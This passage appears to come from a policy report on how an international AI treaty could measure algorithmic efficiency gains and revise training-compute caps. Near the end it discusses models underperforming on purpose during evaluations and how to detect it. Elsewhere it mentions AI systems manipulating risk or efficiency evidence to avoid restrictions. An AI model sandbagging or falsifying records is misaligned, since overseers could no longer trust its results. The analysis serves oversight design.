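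Scher and colleagues consider a week's run on undeclared chips feasible and a two-year run somewhat impractical, but they don't set a threshold between them. If the treaty body wants a secret run at the cap to take at least a year on 16 chips, it can't lower the cap below about 5 x 10^23 FLOP, half its starting level. Even if the cap falls only 1.5-fold a year, it reaches that floor in 1.7 years. Lowering it further while keeping the one-year minimum would require smaller permitted clusters.

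By this standard, one of the draft's limits is already below the floor. It forbids using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, but 16 unmonitored chips can perform that much computation in 73 days. Inspectors would have to rely on informants and intelligence to catch a developer who exceeded the limit in secret.

Scher and colleagues expect that the body might have to reduce the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to eight. Halving the cluster makes up for halving the cap, but each halving of the cap offsets less than eight months of efficiency gains at a threefold annual rate and less than five months at a sixfold rate. Four halvings would leave a single chip, and at a threefold rate the body would use up all four in two and a half years.

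Each reduction in the limit also makes illegal clusters harder to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to locate. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because lower limits become increasingly infeasible. A lower limit would also affect many more people. Few individuals own 16 H100s, but a single one cost about $31,000 in 2025, which small companies and university groups can afford.

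A cap below the floor still binds every monitored data centre, where the largest runs would have to take place, and it deters companies that want to sell their models openly. But it no longer gives governments confidence that nobody is breaking the rule in secret, and the draft depends on that confidence because the United States and China don't trust each other.

### If algorithmic progress continues

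*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write the treaty draft, so his paper isn't an independent assessment of it. He cites a range of three- to sixtyfold a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency. He warns that governments may have to lower the cap, and that small, unmonitored clusters may become able to train dangerous models whatever the cap is.

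Barnett concludes that if progress continues unabated, compute-based governance would probably become infeasible at some point, for example once a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Researchers can't be made to forget a published method, and Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. He considers the spread of untracked hardware, which inspectors can confiscate, only difficult to reverse.

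The time until that point depends heavily on the rate. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. One H100 performs about 6 x 10^22 FLOP in two years, roughly 1/1,600 as much. If efficiency improves at a constant rate, that H100 could match a 10^26 FLOP run that used today's methods after about 18 years of 1.5-fold progress a year, 6.7 years at threefold, 4.1 at sixfold and 1.8 at sixtyfold. A consumer chip is slower, so it would need more years of progress. These estimates are for capabilities that already exist, and nobody knows whether a catastrophically dangerous model needs more or less compute than that.

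Barnett also argues that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research if they wanted to restrain progress for more than a few months. This argument is most convincing at the fast end of his range. Under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used in today's largest runs, permitted runs would match those runs after 1.1 years if efficiency grew sixtyfold a year, but only after 4.2 years if it grew threefold. Restrictions could be urgent even at the slower rate if models just above the cap are already close to dangerous.

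Distributed training could lower the enforcement floor further. Ten groups with 16 chips each could together perform 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if they lost no speed by working over the internet. The draft forbids linking small clusters, but inspectors would have to detect the links. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, and reducing their permitted size if that isn't enough. He acknowledges that monitoring smaller clusters would be harder and more intrusive.

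Barnett expects no clear signal before governments lose control, because nobody knows how much untracked hardware is too much or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. He therefore advises governments to act early. Better estimates of the efficiency rate would only partly solve this problem. A treaty body could use them to predict when 16 chips will be enough to train a model with a known capability, but not to determine whether that capability is dangerous.

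## What developers know that outside estimators do not

Outside researchers infer the rate of efficiency gains from published scores, prices and estimates of training compute. The companies that trained the models have records of how much compute each run used and of how new methods compared with old ones when they were deciding which to adopt. A treaty body couldn't use these records to determine how fast algorithms will improve under a cap, but it could use them to remove several of the errors that make the published ranges so wide.

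### Records that would narrow the estimates

The simplest record developers have is the actual training compute of each model. Suppose outsiders' estimates for an old and a new model are each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the ratio of the estimates is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7, so a real threefold reduction in training compute could easily look like anything from 1.1-fold to eightfold. A developer's chip logs would remove this error.

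Accurate compute figures alone don't show how much of a model's improvement came from better algorithms, better data or larger runs. A developer can separate these effects by running ablation experiments, which change one component at a time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls the compute-equivalent gain from such a change a "compute multiplier". He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds many multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10.

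About eight small improvements, or two medium ones, would make training four times as efficient if the gains multiplied in full. Because gains often overlap, a treaty body should ask for tests of whole training recipes as well as of single changes. Developers have already paid for experiments that provide such evidence. Erben and colleagues consider gathering it by experiment prohibitively expensive, and ask whether regulators could fund a few targeted studies.

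A developer can train models of many sizes with the same recipe and measure how performance rises with compute. The slope of these internal scaling curves would let estimators convert higher scores into compute savings. Ho, Denain and colleagues had to estimate the slope from three families of Meta models, which gave very different yearly rates of efficiency gain. If a developer's curves extended to 10^24 FLOP, they would also show whether savings grow with scale, which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from far smaller runs.

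Published estimates also miss the techniques that companies keep secret. If companies disclosed these techniques and the date of each discovery, the treaty body could see how much further the compute requirement has fallen and how quickly secrets spread between rivals. It could also use records from only two or three developers to test Ho's assumption that all developers have equally good methods.

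Failed runs matter because public data consist almost entirely of successes. Amodei mentions that companies use many of their chips for research, and sometimes to train larger models that need more than one attempt. If a method saves compute in small tests but fails in a large run, only the developer knows. Records of failures would also help the treaty body distinguish how much compute a capability takes when a developer already has the recipe from how much it takes when the developer must still find it.

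### How little developers publish

Earlier researchers could work from public code and published papers, but by 2025 much less was available about the leading models. Erben and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had released specialised reasoning models, but only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. Erben and colleagues based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with AI companies' employees. Scher and colleagues, who used Epoch AI's database to plot the training compute of notable models, found confident estimates for only some of them.

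When a company releases a model openly, as DeepSeek does, anyone can count its parameters, but Amodei points out that outsiders can't verify how many tokens the company trained it on. An error in the token count changes the compute estimate in the same proportion. With a closed model, outsiders can't count the parameters either.

Estimators such as Epoch AI can try to estimate a model's training compute from the size of the company's data centres and the likely training time, or infer it from the model's benchmark scores. The second method can help a regulator find unreported runs, but it is useless for measuring efficiency because it assumes the relation between compute and performance that the analyst is trying to measure.

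Outsiders know even less about post-training. Amodei thought that producing DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3 was "probably very cheap". Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of R1's compute. Both may be right, since a fifth of several million dollars is little money for a frontier company. But a fifth of R1's roughly 4 x 10^24 FLOP is 8 x 10^23 FLOP, which is eight times the limit Scher and colleagues propose for further training of an existing model.

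### What developers have said about the rate

The best-known estimate from inside a frontier company is Amodei's guess, in an essay, that efficiency improves "maybe ~4x/year". He contrasts this with the 1.68-fold yearly rate that his former team at OpenAI published in 2020. He notes that the older figure left out hardware, but doesn't make clear whether his own includes it. If it does, and chips become 1.3 to 1.4 times cheaper to use each year, algorithms account for about a threefold yearly gain. His guess is therefore about equally consistent with the threefold estimate and a somewhat higher one. He also made it at a time when, by his account, companies still spent little on training models to reason and could get huge gains by spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million.

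Amodei used the guess of a fourfold gain per year to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was no breakthrough. At that rate, he expected a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to cost three to four times less to train by the time V3 came out. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse than Sonnet on the scaling curve, so a training cost eight times lower than Sonnet's would have been on trend.

Amodei put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's" and declined to be more exact. DeepSeek reported about $6 million for V3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost a fifth as much, and the saving was 2.5-fold after adjusting for V3's lower quality. If Sonnet cost $50 million, the adjusted saving was about fourfold. The saving implied by Amodei's comparison therefore depends heavily on Sonnet's exact cost.

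Anthropic has also used effective compute in its safety rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to comprehensively assess any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. One criterion was a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky domains. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024. If efficiency also tripled each year, a developer on that trend would have met the criterion every six to seven months.

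The other criterion was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other techniques for getting more out of a model. Anthropic said it counted these in calendar time because "we do not yet have a metric" for their effect. So in May 2025 even a company with full access to its own records couldn't convert the gains from these techniques into an equivalent amount of compute with any precision, and a treaty body with those records would have had the same difficulty.

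The third version of the policy, in force since February 2026, applies a similar idea to the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats a doubling of the normal rate of progress as one sign that AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. A footnote gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double that rate, the scaleup would be about 81-fold in a year, and efficiency would have to improve 27-fold if compute still grew only threefold.

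The threefold figure in that footnote is an illustration, so it shouldn't count as a developer's estimate. The rule is more useful for showing which records Anthropic needs to keep. To apply it, the company must compare current progress with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. A treaty body could ask for those records of past progress.

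Developers have also published figures on how much AI speeds up their own research, but Tadepalli notes that each company reports different statistics. Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It released only aggregate shares, so Tadepalli could not use the data. Even the full data would show how much of the research AI had automated, not how fast algorithmic efficiency was improving.

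### Incentives to understate and overstate

Amodei was defending export controls on chips and arguing that DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, had done nothing exceptional. A high estimate of the historical rate of efficiency gains helped this argument because it made DeepSeek's low costs look normal. Companies that are raising money also have reason to advertise fast progress.

A treaty would reverse these incentives. A developer or state bound by the cap would gain by understating its progress, since a lower measured rate would keep the cap higher. The ban on algorithmic research in the draft by Scher and colleagues adds another motive, because reporting a new method may mean admitting a violation. Campaigners for tighter limits would still have reason to overstate the rate, and so would a state that expects a cut to hurt its rivals more than itself. Records from before the negotiations are therefore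 especially valuable, because developers made them to guide their own spending.

Statements are most informative when they go against the speaker's interest. If a developer under the cap reports a larger saving than the treaty body had assumed, the body can treat the figure as a credible minimum. A low figure from the same developer is weak evidence without supporting records. A campaigner for lower limits has the opposite incentive, so MIRI's reasons why its own estimate may be too high deserve more weight than its headline figure of sixtyfold.

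Some statements pass this test. Anthropic gained nothing by admitting that it couldn't measure the effect of post-training improvements. Amodei called DeepSeek's engineering innovations "genuine and impressive" in an essay meant to play down the company's achievement. His praise is good evidence that the innovations were real, although it doesn't show how much compute they saved.

His assurance that Anthropic used no larger or more expensive model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker evidence, because it makes Anthropic look good and outsiders can't check it. They need to know whether it is true to decide whether to exclude the model from their estimates as distilled.

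### Ways to obtain the records

Scher and colleagues propose the most demanding disclosure rule. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to submit all training code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing at the training site. The technical body could then request the finished model and its checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. It would know exactly which recipe the developer used and, after testing the model, how well the model performed for that much compute.

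To learn how much compute the recipe saves, the body would also need a comparison model trained with older methods. The rule covers only new runs, so it wouldn't give the body the records it needs to estimate the rate of progress before the treaty. A separate, one-time duty to disclose past runs and comparisons would close that gap. The rule also exempts runs below 10^22 FLOP, where developers can test many new methods.

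European law could supply part of the historical record. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend that the notice include the training time, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the basic design of the model. They also want developers to calculate the compute in two ways, from the hardware and from the size of the model and its data. Such notices would replace outsiders' guesses with checked figures, but they wouldn't show how much compute any particular method saves.

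Erben and colleagues also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Such a result could come from a better algorithm, distillation, or a false report, and the body would still have to find out which.

Hardly any new model would exceed the European threshold under a treaty cap of 10^24 FLOP, so these notices would mainly help establish a baseline before a halt. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so regulators can focus on fewer models. That may suit the Commission, but it would leave a treaty body with less data.

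Interviews could supply information missing from the files, such as why a company abandoned a method or which of many changes mattered most. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview people who have worked on restricted research, mainly to check that they have stopped. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, so interviewers could reach a large share of them. If researchers from rival companies separately described similar savings, that would be stronger evidence than any single account.

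However, people may be less candid about recent work because an official from their own country may sit in and the work may be illegal. The draft requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. Researchers would have more reason to use it if reporting promptly protected them from punishment.

Whistleblowers could expose false figures, for example if a company measured an eightfold saving but told inspectors it was twofold. The draft forbids retaliation, cancels secrecy agreements that would prevent a report and offers asylum. It lists falsified declarations among the violations people can report. But the required declaration contains a FLOP estimate and no efficiency figure, so a company could omit its savings without falsifying anything. The technical body may request further documents about a run, and could use this power to make developers state their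 own best estimate of the saving.

Outside auditors could examine records that companies won't publish. Anthropic removes sensitive details of its training methods from the public versions of its Risk Reports, but aims to have independent experts review the reports. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has had the power since April 2026 to request such a review and approve the reviewers. The reviews concern risk, but anyone checking whether progress has doubled would need to see evidence of its earlier pace.

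In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also made voluntary pledges to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators might see failed runs and informal comparisons that never reach a written report. How much they could add to an efficiency estimate depends on whether they may read training records and pass figures on. Scher and colleagues propose instead that the United States and China place auditors in selected high-risk organisations, including former AI research organisations.

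Auditors may also have to check whether the records are reliable. Anthropic warns that AI systems might manipulate the evidence for a risk assessment when they do much of the research and analysis behind it. AI systems that compile efficiency records could manipulate those too, especially if a lower cap would restrict the systems.

### Keeping the secrets from spreading

A treaty body that gathered every developer's best methods would hold an extremely valuable collection. If the methods leaked, people everywhere could train better models below the cap, including on unmonitored hardware, and governments couldn't reverse the leak. The body would have collected the methods to help decide whether to lower the cap, but a leak could itself make lowering it necessary. Scher and colleagues concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

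Their draft requires that access to training data be supervised and logged, and forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from the site. They suggest following intelligence agencies in giving each person only part of the information and letting nobody pass it on without the supplier's permission. They also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks. These measures protect files better than ideas, because an inspector who understands a method that halves the compute needed can remember it without copying anything.

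Another provision of the draft weakens the safeguards by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, without filtering. This lets each country verify compliance for itself, but it would also give each country the methods of the other's companies. Companies have another reason to hide their secrets if they expect them to reach their strongest competitors.

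Secrets can also accumulate in one place inside a company. Anthropic intends to collect logs of all critical AI development work centrally and have AI search them for threats, as part of its plans for highly automated research. An auditor or a thief could reconstruct much of the company's progress from such logs.

The treaty body could reduce the danger by collecting measurements of compute savings instead of training recipes. A developer would train one model with a fixed older recipe and another with its best current one, both on its own premises. Inspectors would certify how much compute each model needed to reach the same score. They would take away only the score and the two FLOP counts, which are enough to calculate the efficiency gain for that capability.

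A developer who wants a high cap could cheat by holding back its best method or improving the older recipe, so someone would have to read the code. American and Chinese inspectors would already read it for runs above 10^22 FLOP, because the draft requires them to check that developers use only approved techniques. Certified comparisons would therefore keep the recipes out of central files and away from most governments, but not from the United States and China, the two countries most able to exploit them.

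## Measuring efficiency while a halt is in force

During a halt, the treaty body needs to know how fast algorithms are still improving. Company records show how fast they improved before the treaty, but that rate may be a poor guide. The published estimates come from years when AI companies kept hiring researchers and buying chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban algorithmic research, including funding, teaching and publishing it. An effective ban would slow progress, but it would also stop the publication of papers like those outsiders have used to measure that progress.

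### How much a research ban could slow progress

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists describe how efficiency depends on research effort. They start from a standard model of innovation:

dA/dt = c x R^λ x A^(1 - β)

A is algorithmic efficiency and c is a constant. R is research effort, which combines researchers, chips for experiments and AI systems that do research. λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly gains become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues assume that A and R have both tripled each year. They base the figure for R on the staff of leading AI companies, which grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips, which grew 3.3-fold. On these figures, companies had to triple their effort every year to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate.

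The two growth rates imply that λ equals β, but they don't determine their shared value. The table sets both to 1 and shows how much efficiency would rise after a treaty took effect.

| Research effort under the treaty | Gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling every year | 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold |
| Stays at its starting level | 2.1-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
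| Falls to a tenth | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |

If researchers often duplicate each other's work, losing most of them slows progress less. With λ and β at 0.5, a 90% cut in research effort would still allow a 1.4-fold efficiency gain in the first year and a 2.3-fold gain over three years. Nobody has measured either value under a research ban, so these figures can't replace a measurement, but they do show why a threefold rate would be hard to sustain once research effort stopped growing.

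How far research effort would fall depends partly on how much compute is available for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and only about 10% for the final training of its models. A cap on single training runs wouldn't remove the compute for experiments. With 10^25 FLOP, a developer could do a thousand runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each, and none would need approval under the draft. Only the research ban and chip monitoring would restrict them.

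Economists also don't know how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in relative prices, but their findings were inconclusive. As a cheap alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. A treaty body could ask the same question of managers who had left the industry.

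Work on small models suggests that progress could continue without large runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or 2.5-fold a year, and they attribute the fall to better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found much slower progress at small scale, but they counted operations (FLOP) rather than training time. Code that makes better use of the same chips shortens training without reducing the number of operations, so the 700-fold figure probably overstates the gain that matters for a cap.

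### Research that would continue

States outside the treaty could keep improving algorithms and could hire researchers from member states. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the members' advantage in compute. It also warns that even a few researchers moving abroad could make a large difference, because few people can advance the frontier. It therefore wants the ban to apply to people wherever they work, and governments to fund safer research jobs for former AI developers. A treaty body would have to track foreign research long before any outside state caught up, since people in member states could copy a method as soon as it leaked or was published.

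Member states might also run secret programmes. Barnett notes that governments may refuse inspectors access to classified research, which leaves rivals uncertain even if no programme exists. He expects that governments would struggle to recruit top researchers in secret because there are so few of them. This scarcity offers less protection against unconventional approaches to AI, because Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might be enough to develop one.

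People would also keep finding better ways to use existing models. The draft's list of approved training techniques includes only methods that change a model's parameters, so it doesn't cover prompting. The research ban covers better inference algorithms, but users can find better prompts by trial and error without a laboratory or a training run.

### AI systems as researchers

The draft lets existing models stay in use, and some of them can already do parts of AI research. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a small unmonitored cluster could run AI models as researchers.

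Most of the 2026 evidence on how useful AI systems are for AI development comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company works faster because it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no system can yet design and build its own successor without human help. Cunningham and colleagues cite two figures from it. Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. None of these figures measures how much faster algorithmic efficiency improved.

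Cunningham and colleagues use such evidence to judge whether AI progress could speed up without any growth in staff or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This case matters to a treaty body because a halt is meant to hold down both. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which builds on the combined benchmark score of Ho, Denain and colleagues. In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

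The economists estimate that the actual increase is about 9% per index point. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A 9% gain per point, compounded 16 times, gives a factor of four. The economists think the survey figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing.

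The 15% threshold assumes that efficiency has grown threefold a year. If the rate were tenfold, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses for training that includes post-training, the same formula would give a threshold of about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If AI had only doubled productivity, the top of the range in another survey of technical workers, the gain per point would be about 4%, below both thresholds. The answer therefore depends on the efficiency rate and on AI's effect on productivity, and nobody has measured either well. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two co-authors write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

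Current AI agents seem to run out of ideas quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished more slowly. The ag ​ents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about agents in general.

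*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, suggests that AI agents will find pre-training especially hard to improve, because testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. Better prompts and supporting software are much cheaper to test. During a halt, agents might therefore find better ways to use existing models before they reduce the FLOP needed to train new ones.

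A halt would weaken the feedback loop by stopping companies from training AI systems that are better at research, but the existing systems would remain. Suppose the halt cut research effort to a tenth and AI made the remaining effort four times as productive. With λ and β at 1, the first-year gain would be 1.4-fold, compared with 1.1-fold without AI's help.

### What Article XIII would measure

Because the rate of efficiency gains under a halt is hard to predict, the treaty body has to measure it. Article XIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues allows the body to test any model from a declared training run, either at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. Member states might receive a summary of the results, but not access to each other's models. The body would use the results to judge whether to revise the compute limits, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the definition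 of banned research.

The body would learn what each level of compute can achieve by comparing models from training runs of different sizes. Scher and colleagues also want it to track new prompting methods that make old models more capable. To do this, it could keep a fixed set of models from before the treaty and retest them each year with the best prompts and tools available. Any rise in scores would come from better prompts and tools, since the models' parameters would not have changed.

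A more serious weakness of the curve from declared runs is that it measures only approved techniques, because runs above 10^22 FLOP may not use any others. Suppose developers train models with 10^23 FLOP every year, and the models always score about 60 on the body's test. If a secret group finds a method that reaches the same score with a quarter of the compute, the declared models will still score about 60, so the body would see no progress even though a violator could reach that score with 2.5 x 10^22 FLOP.

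The approved list also distorts the timing, because a new technique moves the curve in the year the body approves it, which may be long after its discovery. Developers of permitted models may also be aiming for cheap products rather than the capabilities the body wants to track. A rising curve is therefore good evidence that efficiency has improved, but a flat one is little evidence about methods outside the list. Scher and colleagues themselves expect monitoring to keep the body only "(somewhat) up to date".

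The body can learn about hidden methods from seized code, papers published in non-member states, reports of accidental discoveries, interviews and whistleblowers. It has to train models with a method to find out how much compute the method saves.

### A design for reference runs

Scher and colleagues leave the review methods to the treaty body, so the body could add yearly reference runs that it carries out or supervises. Their draft also allows exceptions for safety evaluations, which might give the body a legal basis for testing techniques outside the approved list.

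1. The body uses two training recipes. One is a baseline that it fixes when the treaty begins, and the other is the best recipe it currently knows, including methods it has learned of from violations.
2. It trains models of five sizes with each recipe, for example at 10^21, 3.2 x 10^21, 10^22, 3.2 x 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. It adjusts settings such as the learning rate separately for each size, with equal care for both recipes.
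3. It repeats every run three times with different random starting parameters and a different order of training data.
4. It gives all models the same tests, with the same tools and the same limit on computation per answer.
5. It fits a curve to the scores and measures how far the curve for the best recipe has moved sideways since last year.

These 30 runs would take about 8.8 x 10^23 FLOP, less than one run at the cap of 10^24. They would take 1,000 H100s about ten days at the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume. The baseline recipe is a control. If its score changes from one year to the next, something in the software, the hardware or the tests has changed.

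Over a limited range, the scores may rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, as in the equation Ho, Denain and colleagues used. If each tenfold increase in compute adds k points, and the score at a fixed amount of compute rises by Δ points in a year, the efficiency gain for that year is a factor of 10^(Δ/k).

In an invented example, last year's best recipe needed 10^23 FLOP to score 60 and this year's needs 4 x 10^22, a 2.5-fold efficiency gain. If k, the number of points added by a tenfold increase in compute, is 10, the new recipe scores about four points more than the old one at the same compute.

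Suppose that scores from repeated runs of the same recipe and size have a standard deviation of two points. With k at 10, a two-point difference corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in compute. The table shows how this noise affects the estimate if the body compares equal numbers of runs from the two years.

| Runs in each year | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5-fold | 0.7 to 9 |
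| 4 | 2.5-fold | 1.3 to 4.7 |
| 15 (five sizes, three repeats) | 2.5-fold | 1.8 to 3.5 |

The body couldn't tell from a single run per year whether efficiency had improved. With 15 runs per year, it could be confident of an improvement, but its estimate of the size would still span a twofold range.

Slow progress is much harder to detect. A 1.1-fold gain, as in the table's example of a strict ban, would raise the score by only 0.4 points, and the body would need about 180 runs in each year to distinguish that from noise. The body should therefore compare each year's results with those from the treaty's first year. Five years of 1.1-fold gains compound to a 1.6-fold gain, or about two points, which the body could detect with 15 runs.

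### Errors that more runs don't remove

The intervals above cover only random differences between runs, so they don't account for test questions leaking into the training data. If that happens, all the new models score too high, and the body mistakes memorised answers for better training. The risk grows with time, because the body has to reuse its tests to keep results from different years comparable. It could keep the questions secret, prepare several versions of each test and replace one version a year. It would also save the old models and test them on each new version, so that it didn't mistake an easier test for progress.

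Because the body controls the training data for reference runs, it can search that data for test questions. Using the same data every year would make leaked test questions less likely, but it would miss gains from better data, which may be a large part of progress. The body could train some models on the fixed data and others on the best data available. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the gain came from the data, as long as the new data contained no test questions.

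Developers might also make their models fail on purpose. A company that wants to keep the cap high could skip the last stage of training before a review under Article XIII, or train the model to give wrong answers on topics the company expects the test to cover. A model might even do badly without its developer intending it, for example if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

The body can look for this by training the model a little further on similar questions. If its score jumps far more than a comparable reference model's, the model probably already had the ability. The body could also test whether any of the run's earlier checkpoints did better than the final model. Reference runs give companies fewer chances to cheat, but the officials who run them may come from countries that also have an interest in the result.

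Extrapolation from small runs has misled researchers before, as with the scaling rule by Kaplan and colleagues that Chinchilla scaling replaced. Gundlach and colleagues explain that later studies traced the mistake partly to the small models in the original experiments. The two rules were about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverged only in larger runs.

In the invented example, the reference runs end at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap. The interval of 1.8 to 3.5 assumes that the old and new curves have the same slope. If the body lets the slopes differ and extends both lines to 10^24, the interval around a 2.5-fold gain widens to between 0.9 and 6.7. Even this range is too narrow if the true relationship isn't a straight line. One run with each recipe at the cap would check the estimate directly, but those two runs would need more than twice the compute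 of the other 30 combined.

### When measurement becomes dangerous

A reference run at the cap could also produce a model the treaty is meant to prevent. With a recipe 2.5 times as efficient as the baseline, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a baseline run of 2.5 x 10^24, not far below the 3 x 10^24 used for DeepSeek-V3. If efficiency kept improving under a fixed cap, the body's test models would become steadily more capable. Barnett warns that other states may be unable to verify that every copy of a dangerous model is gone, because the parameters of leading open models fit into about one terabyte.

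If the body searches for the best recipe only among methods it has learned from others, it will underestimate what a skilled secret group could do. It could employ its own researchers to look for better methods, but they would be doing the work that the treaty bans, and a leak could spread their results. Their findings would also be hard to interpret, because a small official team might discover less than a hostile state would, or more than anyone else would have.

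The body should therefore test known methods first, starting with the smallest runs. It could move to a larger size only if the smaller models stayed below a fixed capability level and the larger run's result could affect its decision about the cap. This would mean training fewer powerful models, but estimates at 10^24 FLOP would have wider uncertainty intervals.

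## Evidence rules in existing regimes that revise limits

Even careful measurements of algorithmic efficiency will give a range, so a treaty body needs a rule for turning that range into a new cap. Governments already have rules of this kind. Two AI laws provide for updating a compute threshold, and through the treaties on ozone, whaling and toxic chemicals, governments have decades of experience with limits that depend on uncertain science.

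### The European Union's compute threshold

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The developer may still train and sell the model.

Under paragraph 3, as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" (secondary laws) to amend the threshold in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". It must do so "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty. But the paragraph sets no deadline, method or required level of confidence, so the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

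The paragraph also does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. It should rise if "the state of the art" means the largest current models, but fall if the phrase means a fixed level of capability.

A wrong threshold does limited damage because the Act allows corrections for individual models. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, but must substantiate the claim. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A treaty that bans training above a cap has less room for such corrections, because nobody can test a model before it is trained.

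### The Joint Research Centre study and the Commission's inaction

The most detailed advice on revising the threshold is in a 2025 study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, though their views are not the Commission's own. They see better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold. Two other considerations favour raising it: a regulator can assess only a limited number of models, and society may learn to cope with capabilities that were once risky.

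On balance they favour raising the threshold, initially to 10^26 FLOP. They believe frontier training runs are growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, though they call the measurement uncertainty high. At four- to fivefold growth a year, a threshold reviewed every six months would have to allow for the largest runs doubling in size. They treat lowering the threshold as a last resort because it would bring in many older models. Even at 10^25 FLOP, their forecasts of the number of models covered on dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

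Erben and colleagues compare several ways of revising the threshold. The Commission could tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. This would work automatically but might miss efficiency gains. Scheduled reviews allow proper consultation, but developers can plan around the dates, and progress may be too fast for the schedule. The researchers lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with formal reviews twice a year. Emergency changes could deal with sudden breakthroughs, and a minimum period between ordinary changes would give developers some stability.

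Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and what evidence there is of better algorithms. The study doesn't specify how strong the evidence of better algorithms must be. It warns that companies could disclose information selectively to influence the threshold, even by revealing capabilities they don't plan to deploy. A treaty body would face a stronger version of this problem, since its decision would determine which models companies may train at all.

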